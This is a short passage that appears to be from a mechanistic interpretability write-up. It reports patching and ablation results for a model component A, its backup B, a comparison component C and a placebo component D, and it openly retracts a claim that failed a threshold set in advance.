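> Our first claim, that A is responsible for the output, failed. Restoring A in corrupted runs raises the output by 2.0, out of a total gap of 2.8, but removing it from clean runs lowers the output by only 0.5. The difference (−1.5, 95% interval −1.7 to −1.3) is well beyond the limit of 0.5 that we set in advance. We now claim only that restoring A recovers most of the output. This assumes that our corrupted prompts remove the relevant information and nothing else that matters, and that our output measure captures the behaviour. B is a known rival to A because it supplies 1.5 of the output when A is missing. Removing B alone has no effect, but removing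 both lowers the output by 2.0, a cross-interaction of +1.5. We found B on separate prompts by removing each other component together with A, and we did not search for groups of backups that compensate for one another. Removing A did not change an unrelated output, and removing D, a component whose activation changes by as much as A's, did not change the main one. Neither placebo could have detected B. Restoring A raises the output by 1.2 more than restoring C, and this gap changed by at most 0.6 between the prompt families we tested. Restoring A would still have the larger effect on a new family if the gap changed by less than twice that amount (breakdown value 2). The order reverses for removal, where removing C lowers the output by 0.8 and removing A lowers it by 0.5.
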